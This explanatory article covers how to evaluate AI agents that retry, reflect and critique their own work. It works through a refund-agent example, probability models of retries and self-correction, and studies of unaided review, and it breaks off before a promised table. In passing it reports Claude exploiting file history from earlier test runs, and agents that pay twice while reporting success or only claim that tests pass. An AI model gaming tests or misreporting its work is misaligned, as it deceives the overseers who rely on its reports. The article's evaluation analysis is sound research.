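# Evaluating AI agents that retry, reflect and correct themselves

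## What retry, reflection and self-critique loops are

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a goal over several steps by calling tools, such as a search engine or a payment system, and reading the results. Many agents use retry loops, in which they repeat an action that failed, reflection loops, in which they write down what went wrong and use the note in the next attempt, or self-critique loops, in which they criticise their own work and revise it. Developers add these loops because an agent often completes a task on the second try after failing on the first. A loop can also repeat an error or hide it, which makes it harder to judge before release how far to trust the agent.

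### An agent that pays refunds

An agent might handle refunds for an online shop. A customer writes that a kettle arrived broken and asks for the money back. The agent has to look up the order, check the refund policy, issue the payment and confirm it to the customer.

The model can only produce text, so to look up the order it writes a tool call, which is a short structured request that names a tool and gives its arguments (here, the order number). A program outside the model carries out the request and returns the result. In *The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) write this as Exec(d, u; s) → (f, s′), meaning that running tool d with arguments u while the world is in state s produces feedback f and a new state s′. For the payment tool, f is a message such as "payment accepted" and s′ is the shop's ledger with one more payment in it. The model receives the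 message, and its only information about the ledger comes from that message or a later lookup.

The program around the model is called the harness, or scaffold in some sources. It supplies the model's context, runs the tools, sets limits and controls when to retry. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness sends the model a prompt, and the model either requests a tool call or writes a final reply to the user. If it requests a call, the harness runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. If it writes a reply, the basic cycle ends without checking that the reply is true.

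A run is one attempt at a task from first step to last, with everything recorded. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* separates the record of a run from its outcome, the final state of the environment. If an agent writes that it has booked a flight, the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. For the kettle, the outcome is whether the ledger shows one payment of the right amount, whatever the agent told the customer.

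This way of working goes back to *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), which had a model alternate between thoughts, actions and observations. A thought ("the kettle arrived 12 days ago and the policy allows 30, so a refund is due") changes nothing outside the model, but it stays in the context and influences the next action. An observation is what a tool returns. With one or two worked examples in the prompt, the method beat specially trained agents by 34 percentage points on ALFWorld, a text game of household chores, and by 10 on WebShop, a simulated shopping site.

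Yao and colleagues also read 50 failed runs of ReAct and 50 of a version that reasoned without tools, all on HotpotQA, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles. Invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the failures without tools and none of ReAct's. But reasoning errors made up 47% of ReAct's failures, often because the model got stuck repeating the same thoughts and actions.

Researchers dispute why ReAct worked. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes the gains on tasks such as ALFWorld to how closely the worked examples resemble the test tasks, and finds no benefit from interleaving thought with action. The dispute concerns only the thoughts. Codex and its competitors still use the other half of the design, which feeds tool results back into the model's context.

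### Four ways of trying again

**Repeating a failed call.** If the order lookup times out, the harness can send the same call again without consulting the model, or it can pass the error message to the model and let it choose what to do. Both are called retries, as is starting the whole task again. Good harnesses check the type of error first. In Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, a long-running job that hits an overloaded server or a dropped connection waits and retries, up to three times. A rate limit pauses the job, since another try would only hit the limit again, and a failed login or an empty credit balance stops it until a person steps in. For the refund agent, the tool matters as much as the error. Looking up an order twice is harmless, but a payment call that timed out may have gone through, so repeating it can pay the customer twice.

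**Restarting the task** means that the harness abandons the run and begins again from the customer's message. The new run uses no information from the failed one, but it may take a better path because models sample their words at random. A checker must first decide that the run failed. The checker may be a test suite, a rule, another model or a person.

Restarting looks safer in experiments than it is in a shop, because experimenters usually reset the environment between attempts. Anthropic advises developers to start every test run from a clean environment, because in some internal tests Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the file history from earlier runs. But the shop can't reset its bank account between attempts. If the first run paid the customer and crashed before confirming, the customer already has the money when the second run begins. Tests that start from a clean environment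 miss that case unless someone sets up the half-finished refund as the starting state.

**Reflecting between attempts.** *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) added a written lesson to the restart. An actor attempts the task, an evaluator scores the run, and a third component, also a language model, reads the run and the score and writes a note on what went wrong. The note goes into a memory, which usually holds one to three notes and is added to the prompt for the next attempt. The model's weights don't change. If the refund agent had returned the full price when the policy excludes shipping, the note might be "check whether shipping is refundable before working out the amount."

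On 134 ALFWorld tasks, Shinn and colleagues compared plain restarting with reflection, in which the agent writes notes on a failed attempt before retrying. A crude rule ended an attempt if the agent repeated an action and got the same response for more than three cycles, or took more than thirty actions. Plain restarting stopped helping after six or seven attempts, while the agent with reflection kept improving over twelve and solved 130 tasks. The method failed on WebShop, where the notes were unhelpful and the team stopped after four attempts without progress. So reflection needs a failure that the model can diagnose from its own record, which is easier in ALFWorld because the observations include the permissible actions.

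The pattern is still in use. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) describes a ReAct agent that uses Reflexion and keeps at most three notes in memory, though its evaluator scores each action as it is taken instead of scoring at the end of the attempt.

In self-critique, a model judges its own output and revises it, usually before anyone else sees it. *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) uses one model to write a draft, comment on it and rewrite it for up to four rounds, with earlier drafts and comments kept in its context. For example, a refund agent might draft a confirmation message, notice that it omits when the money will arrive, and add the date.

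Self-Refine raised scores by about 20 percentage points on average across seven tasks, but the gains varied widely by task. GPT-4's score for writing dialogue, based on which reply a judge preferred, rose from 25.4% to 74.6%. On school mathematics, none of the three models gained more than 0.2 points. The weak part was the critique, as ChatGPT commented "everything looks good" in 94% of the mathematics cases. When an outside source flagged the wrong answers, the gains rose above 5 points. A refund agent does both kinds of work, since it writes a polite message and calculates a sum.

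In *CRITIC* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023), the model uses a tool to check its draft before critiquing it. It queries a search engine or runs code, writes a critique based on the result, and revises the draft. It repeats these steps until it finds no fault or reaches the limit on rounds. A refund agent built this way would reread the ledger before deciding whether its confirmation was correct.

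### Where the feedback comes from

Self-Refine and CRITIC have nearly the same structure, but they differ in whether the critique can use outside feedback. Outside feedback is information the model did not produce itself, such as a test result, an error message or a database record. In most of the evidence on self-correction, the results depend on whether the model has this feedback. Without it, the model can rely only on its own judgement of its work.

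Gou and colleagues measured the difference by removing only the search engine from the procedure. The table shows the share of answers that were exactly right on AmbigNQ, a set of factual questions.

| Model | First draft | Revised with search | Revised without search |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo) | 51.8% | 62.0% | 55.2% |
| text-davinci-003 | 44.2% | 50.0% | 42.0% |

Unaided review helped one model a little and made the other worse. Even with search, revision changed some right answers to wrong ones. ChatGPT reached 69.6% when the experimenters let it revise only the answers that were in fact wrong. The ordinary loop, which runs without information about which answers are wrong, scored 7.6 points lower because of those changes.

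Shinn and colleagues ran a similar comparison on 50 hard programming problems in Rust. GPT-4 alone solved 60%. With tests and written reflection it solved 68%, with tests but no reflection 60%, and with reflection but no tests 52%. They attribute the last figure to the agent being unable to tell when its code was already right, so it kept editing and broke it. Each 8-point difference is only four problems, too few to be strong evidence alone. But the result fits the broader literature. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, lists among the field's important findings that unaided self-review does not reliably improve reasoning.

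The two sources of feedback can overlap. In the Reflexion programming experiments, the model wrote its own tests. Running them gave outside feedback, but the model chose what to test, so it could miss the same problems in the tests as in the program. On HumanEval, a set of Python problems, 1.4% of the programs that passed these tests were wrong. On MBPP, another such set, 16.3% were wrong, and GPT-4 scored lower with the loop (77.1%) than without it (80.1%). On HotpotQA, the evaluator compared each answer with the answer key, which is a better signal than any deployed agent is likely to have.

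### Loops in the coding agents of 2026

Anthropic's *Loop engineering* (2026) defines loops as agents "repeating cycles of work until a stop condition is met." A programmer using Claude Code can type a goal, such as a web page performance score of 90, with a limit of five tries. Each time the agent tries to stop, a second model checks whether the condition is met. If it isn't, the agent goes back to work, guided by the second model's explanation of why not.

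According to Anthropic's documentation, that second model calls no tools, opens no files, and sees only what the agent has brought into the conversation. It can read the test output if the agent ran the tests, but if the agent merely wrote that they pass, the model has only that claim to judge by. Programmers who want a firmer check can attach a script that runs whenever the agent tries to stop. In the refund case, the second model is like a colleague who reads the agent's notes, whereas a script could query the ledger.

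OpenAI's Codex has a similar command. *Using Goals in Codex* requires tests, logs or other concrete evidence that the task is complete. Neither the model's belief that it is probably done nor running out of budget counts as success. A companion page, *Follow a goal*, says more loosely that Codex stops when it is "confident it has reached the stopping condition." Which description fits a run depends on whether the user named a check that the agent can carry out.

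### What testing before release is for

Pre-deployment testing is evaluation that developers do before they release an agent to users or give it real permissions. It should first estimate how often the agent fails. The shop might run its agent on 300 old refund requests in a copy of its systems and count the failures. That count covers only the old requests, but the shop wants to know how often the agent will fail on next year's. ExecutiveGov reports that the US standards institute NIST distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from estimated accuracy on the wider population of similar questions, and that the two need different calculations.

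Testing should also show how the agent fails, which requires someone to read the runs. Anthropic does not take a score at face value until someone has read them. Its Opus 4.5 model at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing scientific results. A researcher then found faulty grading and unclear tasks. With those fixed and a less restrictive harness, the model scored 95%.

The remaining use of testing is to decide what the agent may do. In Anthropic's illustrative test for a refund agent, the graders check that the agent verified the customer's identity and that the refund went through and was no more than 100. A shop that sees failures above that amount can send larger refunds to a person. Singapore's government framework for AI agents, announced in MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), also links testing to permissions. Under the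 framework, organisations limit an agent's powers at the outset, according to FutureCIO's *Singapore unveils new Model AI governance framework for agentic AI* (2026). They then test the agent for accuracy, policy compliance and robustness, and release it gradually, according to Mondaq's *Singapore's Agentic AI Framework*.

The experiments above mostly support the claim that loops raise success rates when the outside feedback is good. Showing that loops also make this testing less necessary would take different evidence. Suppose the refund agent completes 90 requests in 100 without a loop and 97 with one. If the other three customers never get their money, they will complain and the shop will pay them. If the agent paid those three twice and reported success, probably nobody will complain. The success rate is 97% either way, but a sensible shop would let the agent pay without approval only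 in the first case.

There is still a reasonable argument for the second claim. A loop with a dependable check does some of a tester's work during use by catching individual failures before they reach a customer. For that to justify less testing, the check must detect the failures that matter, the model must be able to repair them, and the extra attempts must do no harm. Whether these conditions hold depends on the particular model and harness, so the shop would have to test the loop to find out.

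## What probability says about retrying and self-correction

Before the shop tests its loop, it can calculate how much a loop could help. The calculation uses a few numbers, such as how often the agent gets a step right and how often a checker passes bad work. It also relies on assumptions about how one mistake relates to the next, which often don't hold in recorded runs.

### Steps that must all go right

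Suppose a task has N steps, the agent gets each step right with probability p, and one mistake ruins the task. If the steps are independent, meaning a mistake at one step doesn't change the odds at the next, the probabilities multiply and the agent succeeds with probability p^N. The kettle refund took four steps, so an agent with p = 0.99 completes 96% of refunds like it. The same agent's success rate falls below one half once a task reaches 69 steps.

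The horizon H is the number of steps an agent can complete with a chosen success rate s. Setting p^H = s and taking logarithms gives H = ln s / ln p. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to argue that small gains in step accuracy matter more than they seem to. With s at one half, raising step accuracy p from 0.99 to 0.999 lengthens the horizon from 69 steps to 693, although a test of single steps would barely detect the change. The horizon also depends heavily on s. If the shop wants nine runs in ten to finish without a mistake, the agent with p = 0.99 can manage only about 10 steps.

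The formula p^N assumes that every step has the same accuracy, that steps succeed or fail independently, and that the agent never corrects itself. Loops are meant to let the agent correct itself. If the refund agent looks up the wrong order, notices another customer's name and searches again, it can still pay the right refund. p^N therefore underestimates how often such an agent succeeds.

An agent's accuracy per step may rise or fall during a run instead of staying constant. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, therefore treat p^N only as a baseline. Their general formula for the chance of completing all N steps is (1 − λ₁)(1 − λ₂)...(1 − λ_N), where λ at each step is the chance that a run fails there, having survived until then. p^N is the special case in which λ is the same at every step. The half-life model of long tasks also assumes a constant failure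 rate, but per unit of time instead of per step.

Sinha and colleagues tested the assumption with a simple task. They gave models a list of words with a number attached to each, named one word per turn, and asked for the running total. Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns fewer than half of its runs were still free of mistakes. When the researchers planted errors in the history, accuracy on later turns dropped further, though models that reason at length before answering were largely unaffected. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports that accuracy also declines in long agent runs, from 58% of steps correct in the first third of a run to 44% in the last.

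The formula can therefore also be too optimistic. In *Beyond pass@1* (2026), Qwen3 30B completed 75.8% of short tasks. For tasks about four times as long, the formula predicts 0.758⁴, or 33%, but the model completed 22.2%. According to the paper, this is because an agent that forms a wrong hypothesis tends to persist in it. But the average across all ten models was 50.5% on long tasks and 52.1% on very long ones, and with a constant error rate the completion rate would have kept falling. The longer tasks probably differed from the shorter ones in more than length.

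### Trying the whole task again

If an agent solves a task with probability p, then k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. Researchers call this second probability pass@k when they measure it directly. At p = 0.8, the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds is 99.2%. But 99.2% of customers will get the right refund only if the shop also has a perfect checker, one that stops the loop at a right attempt and never at a wrong one.

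Independence between attempts is a strong assumption. Suppose two agents each handle 80% of requests correctly on the first attempt. The first always fails on refunds to gift cards, which make up 20% of requests, and always gets the rest right. The second has an independent 80% chance of success on every attempt, whatever the request. After three attempts, the first agent has still solved only 80% of requests, while the second has solved 99.2% on average.

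A test that runs each request once gives both agents the same score. Running each request twice distinguishes them, because the erratic agent's two results will differ on about 32% of requests and the other agent's never will.

Actual models fall between these extremes. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, analysed a public release of 10,000 attempts at each of 128 mathematics problems. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved the average problem 27% of the time. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would solve 96% of them. Using each problem's measured solve rate instead gives 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the problems. A calculation from the average will be too high whenever tasks differ in difficulty, because the chance of at least one success in k attempts, 1 − (1 − p)^k, rises more slowly as p grows. High solve rates on easy tasks raise the average but can't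 make up for the tasks on which every attempt fails.

Retrying with a different language model helps less when both models tend to fail on the same problems. Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B tended to do so, with a correlation of 0.80 between their solve rates. Iyengar found that mixing the two produced a gain of 1.6 percentage points, compared with the 5 points predicted by treating their failures as independent. Coding agents also share failures. In the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, 26 of the 500 software issues were not solved by any of the 175 systems that developers had submitted.

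For the shop, a retry is therefore less likely to help after a misreading than after a server fault. An agent that misread the refund policy will probably misread it again unless its context has changed, for example through a note like those Reflexion adds.

### Revising an answer

Self-critique carries a risk that a perfectly checked retry does not, because the agent may spoil an answer that was already right. Let a be the share of answers that are right before a review. The correction rate, c, is the share of wrong answers that the review makes right. The corruption rate, γ, is the share of right answers that it makes wrong. The right answers afterwards are the ones that were right and survived, a(1 − γ), plus the ones that were wrong and got fixed, (1 − a)c:

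a′ = a(1 − γ) + (1 − a)c

Suppose an agent gets 800 of 1,000 refunds right, and a review corrects 30% of the wrong answers but makes 10% of the right ones wrong. The review corrects 60 of the 200 wrong refunds and introduces errors into 80 of the 800 right ones, so the total right falls from 800 to 780. The total falls even though the correction rate is three times the corruption rate, because the agent starts with four times as many right answers as wrong ones.

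A second round leaves 768 correct answers and a third leaves about 761. The decline levels off when a round fixes as many answers as it spoils, or (1 − a)c = aγ. Accuracy therefore approaches c/(c + γ), which is 0.75 here. Each round multiplies the distance from this limit by 1 − c − γ, here 0.6, so the gap shrinks from 5 percentage points to 3 and then to 1.8.

The limit does not depend on the starting accuracy. An agent that begins at 60% with the same two rates rises to 66% after one round and approaches the same 75%. The same review process can therefore lower a good agent's accuracy and raise a poor one's.

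In *Correction and Corruption*, Reitich (2026) writes that a review helps if c > γa/(1 − a), where a is the agent's accuracy before the review, c is the share of wrong answers the review fixes, and γ is the share of right answers it spoils. The multiplier a/(1 − a) is 3 for an agent that is right 75% of the time and 19 for one that is right 95% of the time. An agent good enough to release may well be right about 95% of the time, and at that accuracy a review that spoils more than one right answer in 19 makes things worse even if it fixes every error.

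Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derived the same recursion and tested it on question-answering, mathematics and programming tasks. They estimated both rates from a single round of review and used them to predict accuracy over five rounds. The predictions closely matched the measured accuracy. When they set the starting accuracy of Llama3-8B-Instruct to values from 0% to 100%, its accuracy converged to the same level each time. On school mathematics, adding "Are you sure?" to the prompt lowered that level below the model's starting accuracy, and its score fell as predicted.

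They also worked out the case where a perfect checker protects every right answer, so that γ = 0. Accuracy after t rounds is then 1 − (1 − c)^t(1 − a), which approaches 100% as t grows, provided c is above zero. If each revision is a fresh attempt, a and c both equal p, and the expression becomes the retry formula with t + 1 attempts. The retry formula's optimistic results therefore depend on a checker that never lets the loop discard a right answer.

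Measured correction and corruption rates give a rough estimate of the limit. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) tests two review methods on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The first had a correction rate of 40.8% and a corruption rate of 7.5%, which imply a limit of about 84%. The second had rates of 47.1% and 4.5%, which imply a limit of about 91%.

Those limits hold only if the rates stay constant from round to round. They were nearly constant in Yang and colleagues' experiments, but the model saw only the latest answer in each round. An agent often keeps its earlier drafts and criticisms in context, so its third review may differ considerably from its first. The correction rate can also fall as the agent improves. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) found that two weaker models fixed their own errors 1.6 to 1.7 times as often as a stronger one, and suggests that strong models' remaining errors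 are deeper. This evidence is thin because the paper covers only three models, all now old. If the pattern holds more widely, a better agent leaves the reviewer fewer errors, but they are harder to fix.

The corruption rate depends on what else is in the prompt. Reitich had Llama 3.2 revise 357 programs that already passed their tests, and it broke 28. With material from another model added to the prompt, it broke 100. Combining rates measured on separate steps may also give inaccurate predictions. When Reitich used rates from two successive steps to predict the final accuracy on new problems, the prediction for one type of problem was 12 percentage points too high. Estimating the rates separately for that type cut the error to about 2 points.

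A tester also can't work out the two rates from overall accuracy before and after a review. Reitich shows this with results that Huang and colleagues published for GPT-4, which solved 191 of 200 mathematics problems at first and 183 after reviewing its answers. The review might have fixed none of the nine wrong answers and spoiled eight right ones, or fixed all nine and spoiled 17. To find the rates, the tester needs a record of whether each answer was right before and after the review.

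### Accepting work with an imperfect checker

The shop's checker will make mistakes of its own. Let T be the share of right attempts that it accepts and F the share of wrong attempts that it accepts. An attempt is both right and accepted with probability pT, and both wrong and accepted with probability (1 − p)F. Among accepted attempts, the share that are right is therefore

pT / (pT + (1 − p)F)

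Suppose a checker accepts 95% of correct refunds (T = 0.95) and 20% of wrong ones (F = 0.20). On requests that the agent gets right 70% of the time, about 92% of accepted refunds are correct. On hard requests, which the agent gets right only 10% of the time (p = 0.1), about 35% are. The checker's error rates are the same in both cases, but on hard requests the agent makes nine wrong attempts for every correct one, so the checker accepts almost two wrong refunds for every correct one.

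The number of attempts doesn't appear in this expression. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) point out in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that drawing more attempts can't lower the chance that an accepted one is wrong, so the checker caps accuracy however many attempts are made. More attempts only make it more likely that the checker accepts something. Iyengar proves that N attempts deliver a right answer with probability (pT/A)(1 − (1 − A)^N), where A = pT + (1 − p)F is the chance that the checker accepts a given attempt. The table applies this formula to 100 requests of each kind, with the shop paying the first refund that the checker accepts.

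| Requests | Attempts allowed | Right refund | Wrong refund | Nothing accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (p = 0.7) | 1 | 66.5 | 6.0 | 27.5 |
| Ordinary (p = 0.7) | 10 | 91.7 | 8.3 | 0.0 |
| Hard (p = 0.1) | 1 | 9.5 | 18.0 | 72.5 |
| Hard (p = 0.1) | 10 | 33.2 | 62.8 | 4.0 |

The loop is worth using for ordinary requests, but for hard ones it more than triples both right and wrong refunds. With one attempt, the shop could have passed about 72 of the 100 hard requests to a person. With ten attempts, it passes only four to a person, and most of the other 96 end in a wrong payment that the checker approved.

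A real queue contains both ordinary and hard requests, and the hard ones make up a growing share of those still being retried. Suppose 900 of 1,000 requests are ordinary and 100 are hard. The checker accepts most of the ordinary ones early, so by the fourth attempt about two thirds of the requests still in the loop are hard. The share of accepted refunds that are right falls from 89% on the first attempt to 67% on the fourth. A shop that logs the number of attempts could send late acceptances to a person, even without knowing which requests were hard.

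The harm a wrong answer does determines when to stop. If a wrong refund does C times as much harm as a right one does good, another attempt is worthwhile only while pT is greater than C(1 − p)F. On the hard requests, this condition fails once C exceeds about 0.53, so the agent shouldn't attempt them at all if C is 1. In Stroebl and colleagues' programming experiment on HumanEval+, the best number of attempts was often below ten even when attempts cost nothing.

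Like the rates of correction and corruption, T and F can vary. Iyengar found that one fixed set of programming tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those written by GPT-4o. A stronger model makes fewer mistakes, but the tests catch a smaller share of them. So the shop would need to measure T and F again after upgrading the agent, even if the checker hadn't changed.

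Adding more checkers helps only if they make different mistakes. Iyengar studied eight language models as judges on a set of mathematics problems, and at least six of the eight accepted a third of the wrong answers. Taking the majority of nine judgements instead of using one raised the share of wrong answers accepted from 50.7% to 53.4% and left the average ceiling flat. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the same change raised the average ceiling from 57% to 64%. Extra votes raise the ceiling when they lower the ratio F/T, which depends on whether most judges reject a typical wrong answer.

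### Mistakes the agent can still repair

The p^N model assumes that any mistake fails the whole task, while the two-rate model allows any wrong answer to be fixed later. A refund agent should be modeled as something in between, because it can correct a wrong order number by looking the order up again, but another lookup won't recover money it has already paid to the wrong person.

Wang and colleagues describe this with three states. A clean run contains no active error. A contaminated run contains one, such as the wrong order number, but has not yet done irreversible harm. A failed run has done irreversible harm. At each step, a clean run becomes contaminated with probability q. A contaminated run recovers with probability r, fails with probability b, and otherwise stays contaminated.

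| State now | Clean next | Contaminated next | Failed next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 − q | q | 0 |
| Contaminated | r | 1 − r − b | b |
| Failed | 0 | 0 | 1 |

With q = 0.03, b = 0.05 and no recovery (r = 0), about 11% of runs survive 100 steps without failing, and more than half of those are still contaminated. If r is 0.25 instead, about 64% of runs survive, and nearly all of them are clean. These values are illustrative and don't come from measurements of any agent.

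The jump happens because a contaminated run eventually either recovers or fails, and it fails with probability b/(b + r). Without recovery, failure is certain. With r = 0.25, its probability is one in six, so a 3% risk of a mistake at each step becomes about a 0.5% risk of a fatal one. Halving the rate of mistakes with r still at zero would raise survival only to about 31%.

The shop can lower b as well as raise r. If a person has to approve each payment, a wrong order number is less likely to lead to a wrong payment, and the agent has more time to notice the mistake. Limiting what an agent may do can therefore help even when nobody can make the agent more accurate.

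A single recovery rate hides differences between kinds of error. *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents* (2026) splits contamination into two kinds, each with its own recovery rate: malformed calls, which the software running the tool catches, and calls that run normally but do the wrong thing. For example, the payment tool will reject an order number with a missing digit, but it will accept a valid number that belongs to someone else, and the agent will see "payment accepted". The shop would therefore overestimate r if its tests mostly provoked error messages.

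The three-state model also assumes that the next step depends only on the current state, so it gives an agent that picked up a false belief one step ago the same chance of recovering as one that has held it for fifty steps. After fifty steps, the agent may have copied the belief into its notes and based other decisions on it. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026), which fits models of this type to recorded runs, accepts their estimates only when the states and the fit to the data support that assumption.

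An agent can retry without recovering from its error. Wang and colleagues used a language model to annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 34 of the runs, the agents responded to the error, usually with a retry or a new plan, but no response fully removed the error from their working state. The new plan typically changed the next action but kept the belief that had caused the error. Because the sample contains only failures, it leaves out runs in which an agent recovered and succeeded, so it can't supply a value for r.

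## Experiments in which a model reviews its own work unaided

The two-rate formula requires measured values for the correction rate and the corruption rate. In the simplest experiments that could supply them, researchers show a model its own answer and ask it to look for mistakes, without giving it a test result, a search engine or a hint. Most of these experiments use school mathematics because the answers are easy to mark.

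### The early dispute

In 2023, papers such as *Self-Refine* and *Reflexion* reported gains from self-review. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang et al., 2024) argued that such gains often depended on knowing the right answer in advance. An experimenter with an answer key can stop the revisions as soon as the model's answer is right, so the model has no chance to change it to a wrong one.

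In this paper, GPT-4 answered 191 of 200 problems correctly at first, but only 183 after reviewing its work unaided. When it revised only the answers that the answer key marked wrong, it reached 195, which is 12 more than after unaided review. Reitich points out that the gain from 191 to 195 must consist of exactly four corrections among the nine wrong answers.

Kamoi and colleagues reviewed the field in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024) and found no work in which a prompted model successfully corrected its mistakes on general tasks using its own feedback. Correction did work with reliable outside feedback, after large-scale fine-tuning, and on some unusually favourable tasks, such as those whose answers break down into separate parts.

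Telling a model which of its answers are wrong doesn't always help much either. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) told five models whether each of their answers to four-choice questions was right, without revealing the correct choice. Compared with unaided reflection, this raised accuracy by 7.4 percentage points for GPT-4o but only 1.1 for DeepSeek-R1. Some of the corrections were probably luck, since a model that drops a wrong first choice and guesses among the other three will be right a third of the time. When the models revised their answers up to five times without this information, they gained almost nothing after the first pass.

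### What reasoning models changed

The exception for fine-tuning became important once developers began training reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. Developers usually train these models by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The models often stop partway, write "Wait", and go back over a step.

*Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (Silver, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured how well seven models recovered from a mistake partway through a solution. Each model wrote the opening of a solution, another model inserted an error, and the first model continued as if the error were its own. On school mathematics, accuracy fell from 88.0% to 10.8% for the small model Command R7B and from 96.4% to 43.1% for Llama 3.3 70B, but only from 96.4% to 89.3% for DeepSeek's reasoning model R1.

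Llama 3.3 had no special training in self-correction, yet it sometimes explicitly caught the planted error. In one problem, the planted text set overtime pay at 1.5 times the normal rate. Llama calculated the wage using that figure, then wrote that the problem gave 1.2 and recalculated. Silver and colleagues conclude that reasoning training amplifies an ability that models already have. But the ability can be fragile. The reasoning model QwQ scored 66.4% when it had written the opening itself and 24.0% when another model had written it, apparently because the unfamiliar style didn't trigger its usual self-checking.

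Training also produces more false alarms. *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) measured how often a model wrote "Wait" before and after reinforcement learning. The rate rose from 47.1% to 73.7% after passages with a planted error, and from 19.9% to 25.4% after passages without one. If one passage in twenty contained an error, about 87% of the trained model's alarms would follow correct work. A false alarm does no harm if the model rechecks the step and leaves it alone, so the important measure is how often the model goes on to change correct work.

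Counting these revisions accurately is hard because researchers often use a language model to label them. *Inherited, Not Invented* compared two such judges with human experts on 60 sentences. One judge's labels implied that the share of revisions fell from 26.0% to 12.9% during training, while the experts' labels implied that it rose from 1.3% to 15.9%.

### The same error in two places

A model that doesn't correct its own error may lack the knowledge to do so, or it may have the knowledge and not use it. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separates these two cases by putting the same error in different places. In one condition, the user's message contains a question and a wrong answer, such as 1 + 1 = 3. In the other, the user asks only the question, and the wrong answer appears at the start of the model's own reply. If the model corrects the user's error but not its own, lack of knowledge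 can't explain the failure.

The test has 286 trivial questions, 1,313 school mathematics problems with errors written by GPT-4.1, and 448 solutions containing errors that language models had really made. For each model, Tsui calculated a "blind spot":

1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message)

The average blind spot across 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5%. This is the relative drop in accuracy when the error is the model's own instead of the user's, not the share of its own errors that a model fails to correct. On the trivial questions, for example, Claude Sonnet 4 reached the right answer 99.7% of the time when the error was the user's and 42.7% when it was its own, which gives a blind spot of 57%. A model that corrected 10% of the user's errors and 4.3% of its own would have the same blind spot.

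Tsui traces the problem to training data. In most of the ordinary fine-tuning sets he examined, the median example contains no words such as "Wait" or "However" that mark a correction. In two sets generated by reasoning models, the median example contains 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples from one of these sets cut its blind spot by 76.0%. Adding "Wait" after the error cut the average blind spot by 89.3%. This raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy with reasoning mode off from 11.7% to 86.8%, slightly above its score with reasoning on. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot.

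The 64.5% doesn't estimate how models handle mistakes they make naturally, because the planted errors were ones the models could have avoided. A model that knows 1 + 1 is 2 would hardly ever write 3. Natural errors are more likely when the model lacks the knowledge to answer correctly. Tsui collected errors in mathematics and factual answers that models had made and not corrected, and presented them as the user's. The models caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of them. They therefore had the knowledge to catch at least that share, but the test can't show whether they lacked it for the rest.

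### Changing the label on a claim

A harness labels each message in an agent's context as coming from the user, the model, a tool or some other source. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) tested whether the label alone affects correction. They planted a false claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in a model's reasoning and kept the tasks on which the model did not correct it. They then told the model to check its work. In some conditions they also repeated the claim word for word as a user message, a tool result or a note from memory.

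The table shows how often models explicitly said the claim was wrong. Each row covers 30 mathematics tasks, and the right-hand column gives the most effective label for that model.

| Model | Claim only in its own reasoning | Claim repeated under another label |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 87% (memory) |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 17% | 70% (memory) |
| GPT-4o | 40% | 90% (user) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 53% | 93% (user or memory) |
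| Qwen3 30B, with reasoning | 53% | 83% (memory) |
| gpt-oss-20B, with reasoning | 77% | 93% (user or memory) |

The gain for gpt-oss-20B could be due to chance, but the other gains are too large. Repeating the claim draws attention to it, so Chen and colleagues checked whether this added attention explained the effect. When they repeated the claim inside Qwen2.5's reasoning, the rate rose by only 7 points. Putting it in brackets or a neutral tag brought the rate to between 33% and 40%, well below the 70% with the memory label. A general warning that earlier thoughts might contain errors lowered the rate to 3%.

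But relabelling hardly changed the number of correct final answers. The models often recalculated the value correctly without mentioning the mistake. A harness could therefore use relabelling to make corrections visible to someone reading the run, but relabelling can't be relied on to make the agent more accurate. The harness would also need a way to find the suspect claim, because the experimenters knew in advance which claim was false.

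Labels can also make a false claim more persuasive. On tasks that Qwen2.5 normally solved, it adopted a false claim planted in its own reasoning 83% of the time, but adopted the same claim from a user, tool or memory note at most 3.3% of the time. Adding one sentence that told it to treat the memory as true raised the rate for memory notes to 70%. In agents that write notes between attempts, as in Reflexion, a mistaken lesson from one attempt could therefore go unchallenged in the next if the harness presents the old note as established fact.

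### How often review corrects and corrupts

Reitich measured both rates for several kinds of second model call. The experiments in the table gave the model extra material or a choice of answers, so they are tests of review in a broad sense.

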